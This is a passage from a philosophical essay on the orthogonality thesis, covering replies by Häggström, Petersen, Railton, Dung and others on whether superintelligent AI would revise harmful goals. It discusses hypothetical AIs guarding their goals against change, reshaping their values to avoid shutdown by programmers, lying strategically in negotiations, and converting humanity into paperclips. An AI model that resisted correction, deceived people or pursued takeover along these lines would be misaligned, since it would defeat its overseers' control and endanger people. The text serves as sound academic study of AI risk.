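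Müller and Cannon illustrate this with games. Some programs play chess and Go far better than any human, but they aren't dangerous, because they have no information about anything beyond the board. A chess program would become dangerous if it worked out that it could win more games by seizing electricity supplies or killing people. To do that, it would have to step back and consider more than the game. Humans do this too, as when an adult playing chess with a small child decides that the point is for both of them to enjoy it and lets the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could step back far enough to plan a murder couldn't step back a little further and ask whether winning matters.

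Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved Go program called AlphaGo+++. People who accept the standard argument expect it to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and of killing all humans to improve its chances. But they don't expect it to conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this limit on its reasoning is arbitrary.

Müller and Cannon consider four ways of defending the orthogonality thesis. Intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, might be able to but never do so, might reflect but never revise their goals, or might revise them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reject all four because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, which is good evidence that a general intelligence can too. But the thesis says only that great intelligence and bad goals can go together, so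 its defenders don't have to show that no intelligent agent ever revises its goals.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, goes through the same four possibilities. He agrees that a superintelligence must be able to reflect on its goals, because by definition it outdoes humans in virtually every field, including ethics. He also agrees that it would act on any goals it adopted, because in AI theory a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal. People seem to benefit from such reflection now and then, and a machine might too, but this could depend on its design.

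He disagrees about whether the agent would revise its goal. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximizer to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Since it hasn't switched goals yet, it still judges "better" by the number of paperclips. So it asks which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer will nearly always be the one it already has.

Dung makes the same distinction between being able to change a goal and having a motive to. A vegetarian might be offered a pill that would make her love steak and stop caring about animals. She could easily swallow it, and she knows she would be happy with the result, but she refuses because she cares about animals now and taking the pill would lead to more of them being killed.

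Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity, and thinks it is in a sense more basic than self-preservation. A software agent can copy itself or move to another computer, so losing one body may not matter much to it. But if its goal changes, all its copies and abilities may serve a different goal.

Häggström also answers the complaint about AlphaGo+++ by distinguishing the ability to consider a claim from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider anything a human can, but it would be less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Müller and Cannon say the program isn't supposed to have certain thoughts, including that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, that claim is false, because keeping everything else equal includes keeping the number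 of wins equal. If it means less pleasure and more suffering, the program can see that the claim is true, but its only goal is still to win at Go.

Müller and Cannon probably mean that killing everyone is bad whatever anybody wants, rather than either of these things. Häggström accepts that moral truths of that kind could be a problem for his reply. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximizer couldn't look beyond its narrow outlook and adopt a goal that was better by some deeper standard. Häggström answered that such a machine would never have been a paperclip maximizer, since its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is a little circular. It assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal like making paperclips, which is what his opponents doubt.

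He does answer the charge of using "intelligence" in two senses. The machine he describes has every ability that Müller and Cannon's first premise requires, including ethical reasoning, and it uses them all to make paperclips. The remaining disagreement is about whether understanding ethics would lead it to give up that goal.

### When changing the goal pays

An agent that judges everything by its present goal will still change that goal if doing so serves it. Bostrom lists four kinds of case:

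- Other agents can see its goals and will treat it better if it changes them. (An example is the maximizer that starts to value honesty for its own sake so that steel suppliers will trust it.)
- Other agents have preferences about its goals, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.
- One of its final goals is about its own goals. For example, it may want to become compassionate.
- Part of its utility function takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision, so it deletes that part.

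Häggström gives an extreme case in which a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximizer and orders it to start caring about ecosystems instead. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. Häggström thinks the maximizer would promptly obey.

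Whether it should obey depends on how likely it thinks the captor is to carry out the threat. Let q be that probability, and let N be the number of paperclips it would end up with if it refused and the captor was bluffing. If it trusts the captor's promise, it should obey when

10^17 > (1 − q)N

If N is 2 × 10^17, it should obey once q is above 50%. If it has bigger plans and N is 10^20, q has to be above 99.9%. Häggström notes that the example may not work for an agent that uses functional decision theory, a newer theory of rational choice designed partly to make agents resistant to blackmail.

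Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström work out many more cases in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). In most of them, the agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it adopts a new one, cares how other agents will treat it, and has a utility function that those agents can at least partly observe.

They begin with a story about a paperclip maximizer that reaches human-level intelligence and realizes that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they wouldn't believe it, because it would have no reason to keep the promise once they could no longer turn it off. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and makes its code easier to read so they can check the change. Later it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips,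 but by then it no longer wants to.

The same reasoning that leads to this apparent moral improvement can also lead to much stranger goals. A machine negotiating how to split $100 might make itself hate getting less than $80, because the other side would then probably give in. A machine that wants more paperclips and expects to meet enemies might make itself hate green ones. Its enemies would then make as many green paperclips as they could, which would serve its original goal.

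A machine might not even choose to become honest. Miller and colleagues imagine one defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will go away, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who isn't sure will only raid the fields. A machine that can't lie will say the castle is strong whenever it is, so if it says nothing, the attacker will know the castle is weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine loses 100 points if the castle is destroyed and 10 if the fields are raided. An honest machine then loses 50 on average. A known liar always loses only 10, because the attacker can't learn anything from what it says and stays unsure.

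Even a change that benefits an agent can lead to disaster by its original standard. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and both adopt a goal that values the two products equally. They then meet a third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because the three of them will make enough thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of the paperclips. The original paperclip maximizer now wants no paperclips to exist.

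In all these cases, the new goal depends on which other agents are around and what they can do, not on what is worth pursuing. The machine in the story comes to care about its programmers because they can turn it off. If criminals had been able to turn it off instead, it would have come to care about what they wanted.

Miller and colleagues also consider a world crowded with AIs that are barely surviving. Each can gain a slight advantage by giving up some of its original goal and caring more about whatever makes others cooperate with it. Unless they agree to limit this, the survivors might end up with almost the same utility function. Miller and colleagues argue that such cases refute a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, on which nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in any environment. The cases don't refute a weaker form, on which there is some environment where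 they can go together. An AI much more powerful than everyone else, which is the kind people worry about most, can keep its goal because it has no need to please anyone.

### How people change their goals

Humans often change their final goals, which may seem odd if intelligent agents normally keep theirs. Dung offers two explanations. One is that people's real final goals are basic drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up. The other is that humans and AI systems are very different, so intelligence and final goals might be independent in machines even if they aren't in people.

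What people care about seems unlikely to come down to food and oxygen alone. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, uses the example of Ebenezer Scrooge, who stops hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer. One could say that his final goal changed, or that he had always wanted to be happy and found out what happiness required. But "happiness" is so vague that Petersen sees little difference between learning how to get it and learning what it is.

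Häggström thinks people change direction because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any, so they try one thing after another until something suits them. A paperclip maximizer never does this because it already knows what it wants, and he doesn't think that makes it less intelligent. He says the nearest human equivalent may be a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. The comparison isn't perfect, because many addicts wish they could stop wanting heroin, and the maximizer has no such wish.

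People also change their goals on purpose. Bostrom describes somebody who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. She may want to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or she may want the experience of being a parent and accept the change as part of it. Either way, she adopts the new goal because of something she already wants.

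Müller and Cannon say that a human brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and revise it. She surely could, but like the people in Dewey's story about roast pork, she would have other wants to weigh it against, such as rest and company, while the paperclip maximizer has no other wants.

### Learning a vague goal

The machine's goal may not be as clear as this suggests. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that "maximize paperclips" leaves a great deal undecided, such as whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that would snap on first use. If something counts as a paperclip only when it has a fair chance of holding paper, then turning all the paper and people into paperclips would defeat the purpose.

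Programmers can't answer every such question beforehand, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is. This is puzzling, because learning requires a standard of success. If the machine has such a standard, that standard seems to be its real final goal. If it doesn't, any change in its goal is arbitrary and doesn't count as learning. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. The machine would look for a version of its goal that best fits its beliefs and its means of achieving that goal, and it could revise any of the three to improve the fit.

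He then tries to get from coherence to ethics:

- A coherent planner needs its future selves to cooperate with its plans.
- Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between a future self and a different agent that carries on the same work.
- The machine will see that it is carrying on the work of earlier agents too, including its human designers, so their goals will help it decide what its own goal is.
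- The designers' goals are connected in the same way with other people's, so the machine will end up trying to make its goal cohere with everyone's.

Petersen thinks that this last activity plausibly just is ethical reasoning. Even a paperclip maximizer would then aim only for useful paperclips.

The step about the designers is the hardest to accept. A machine could know exactly why its makers wanted paperclips and treat this as a fact about history. It has a reason to care whether its successors share its goal, because they will affect how many paperclips there are, but this gives it no reason to care what its predecessors wanted. If it isn't sure whether 20-nanometre clips count, it might be coherent either to ask what its makers meant or to choose whichever definition lets it make the most clips.

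In his 2020 paper, Petersen himself says that no agent could seek coherence purely for its own sake, because it must already have some wants to fit together. He shows how much these wants matter with the example of the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. Petersen invents scores for three things that Raiffa and his wife might have cared about, and shows that the best choice depends on how much weight each one gets.

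| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights of 5, 3 and 2 | Total with weights of 3, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

Both sets of weights are coherent. The Raiffas' other wants might favour one set, and with enough such wants the answer might become clear. But they would still be working from what they already cared about, and a machine whose wants all concerned paperclips would start from very different ones.

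Petersen put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He thought each of his claims was plausible but knew they were less likely to all be true. For comparison, six independent claims that are each 82% likely have about a 30% chance of all being true. He also allowed for an important exception, saying that people would still be in serious trouble if somebody specified a paperclip's alloy, shape and size so exactly that the machine had nothing to learn. In 2020 he called the comfort his earlier paper offered "pretty cold".

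He still thinks vague goals can be useful. Bostrom has suggested giving a machine the goal of realizing whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. The machine would study the writer to guess what those values were. In the meantime, it would try not to harm anybody, because harm would probably violate them. Such a machine would give up a bad goal if that goal was a wrong guess, but it would do so because its makers had given it the goal of realizing the values in the envelope.

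### Moral learning and general learning

Perhaps a machine can't become generally intelligent without learning to care about the right things. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) explores the possibility that the abilities to respond well to evidence and to ethical considerations have a common source. If so, it would be hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its intelligence.

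His evidence comes from humans. Research suggests that psychopaths, though often imagined as cool and brilliant, have serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves as well as others. This makes it hard for them to stick to long-term plans. Ordinary infants learn about the world partly by learning about the people in it. They gradually discover that others can want and believe different things from them, and by three or four they will question an authority's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair.

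Railton accepts that some manipulative people are intelligent and do very well by exploiting others. But he says exploiting a community that produces knowledge is different from building one, which takes cooperation. Self-driving cars, for instance, would learn to drive safely much faster if they shared their data than if each used its own to get ahead of the rest.

This is a serious reason to think that moral and general learning could go together, but each part of it has a weakness when applied to the paperclip maximizer. A disorder of the human brain may impair both planning and concern for others, but a machine could have one without the other. Railton's ethical machine would give other people's goals weight for their own sake, but a machine can learn to predict people without giving their goals that weight. A paperclip maximizer could cooperate in a community made up of its own copies,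 which could share all their data and trust one another completely because they would all want paperclips.

Dung adds that Railton claims only that moral abilities might normally develop along with others, not that every possible superintelligence would be moral. Even then, Dung says, having moral abilities is different from having moral goals. Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could be the best in the world at writing ethics papers and still not care about doing what is right.

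Moral learning also may not lead to the truth. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* accepts that people's moral intuitions come from surprisingly sophisticated learning, but argues that philosophers who rely on those intuitions still need to give reasons for trusting them. Even if a machine came to care about what it had learned about morality, somebody would have to show that it had learned the right things.

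### Moral truths that motivate

The objection that some beliefs motivate by themselves becomes stronger when combined with moral realism, as *Superintelligence 9*, an essay on Bostrom's later book, points out. The combined argument needs three premises:

- There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
- A sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them.
- Anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.

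A superintelligence would then know that it ought not to turn people into paperclips, and it would have some motivation not to.

These views are common among specialists in metaethics. Dung reports their answers to the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. About 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% favoured anti-realism. Fewer, 41%, favoured motivational internalism, the view in the third premise, while 45% favoured its opposite, externalism. The survey had no question about scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths, but Dung says it plays only a minor role in current debates.

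These figures don't show how many specialists hold both realism and internalism. If the same people answered both questions, the share could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. It would be about 27% if the two views were unrelated, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower.

Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the third premise. They think moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a paperclip maximizer might be neither. They usually add that other motives can override this motivation, which was also one of Bostrom's answers. Häggström therefore sets a stronger condition, that moral knowledge must compel any sufficiently intelligent agent to act on it. He calls this condition, together with the existence of knowable moral truths, the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He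 is sceptical of it but thinks nobody can rule it out.

Even if an agent that understood morality would give up a bad goal, people might not like the result. Häggström points to a case in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) where the true morality is to create as much pleasure as possible. A machine that acted on this would turn all the matter it could into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are nowhere near the best arrangement, so the machine would use people as raw material. Bostrom suggested letting it convert everything except the Milky Way, which would be left for humans.

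### The amoralist

Philosophers usually test internalism with the amoralist, a person who understands morality well in theory but is completely unmoved by it. She could be a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice but sees no reason to follow it herself. Some psychopaths may be real examples. If she sincerely judges that lying is wrong but feels no motivation to tell the truth, strong internalism is false.

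Internalists usually accept that somebody could behave like this professor, but they deny that she is sincerely making moral judgements. R. M. Hare thought that such a person may use "ought" in inverted commas, to mean roughly "what people say I ought to do". Others think that she doesn't fully grasp the concept.

Dung uses this answer to show why internalism gives no protection against a superintelligence. Strong internalism allows for a machine that says "killing is wrong" and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine wasn't making a sincere moral judgement. On Dung's reading, internalism is about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about how moral reasoning will affect a mind.

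A defender of the argument might reply that a superintelligence, by definition, is better than humans at everything, including making sincere moral judgements. If so, Dung's machine isn't a superintelligence. But a machine that is better than humans at everything except sincere moral judgement would be just as dangerous under another name.

Dung's reply works if the link between moral judgement and motivation comes from what "moral judgement" means, but Kant made a claim about reason itself. Müller and Cannon cite him for the view that more rational agents both understand morality better and are more strongly motivated to act on it. If he was right, the professor and the machine fail to be fully rational, not just to meet a definition, and more intelligence might correct that. Dung says a superintelligence can be motivated only by what contributes to its existing goals, but a Kantian would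 reject that assumption.

### Whether acting at all commits an agent to morality

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard gave a modern version of Kant's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She starts from the fact that people can step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them. To answer, they need reasons, which come from how they see themselves. A mother has reasons to look after her child, and a soldier has reasons to obey orders. People can give up any one of these identities, but if they gave up all of them, they would have no reason to do anything.

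Korsgaard concludes that anyone who acts for reasons must value being the kind of creature that needs reasons, which she calls our humanity. She then argues that reasons can't be private, any more than the meanings of words can. If your humanity gives you reasons, other people's humanity gives you reasons too. So anyone who acts is already committed to respecting others, even if they haven't noticed. If this is right, a paperclip maximizer that thinks hard enough about why it acts will find that it has to respect people.

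Many philosophers doubt the move from oneself to others. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's objection that someone like Street's Caligula could be thoroughly coherent. Understanding someone else's reason doesn't seem to give us that reason too. A chess player can see why her opponent wants to take her queen without having any reason to let him.

David Enoch raised a different objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). He argued that even if being an agent requires some commitment, someone might not care about being an agent. He imagined a "shmagent", who does things very like actions but lacks the commitment that would make them real ones. If a philosopher tells the shmagent that he isn't truly acting, he can reply that he is happy with what he is doing. Similarly, even if playing chess requires trying to win, that doesn't give anyone a reason to play chess.

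Korsgaard's defenders answer that nobody can opt out of agency the way they can opt out of chess, since even wondering whether to be an agent requires being one. Enoch replies that being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to care about it. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess may make the moves without caring whether he wins.

The claim that nobody can opt out is also less convincing for machines than for people. Perhaps humans can't help asking whether they have good reasons for what they do. But a machine could calculate how many paperclips each plan would produce and carry out the plan that produces the most, without evaluating whether it had a reason to make paperclips. This machine may not be an agent in Korsgaard's sense, but it could still be one in the ordinary sense of a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals.
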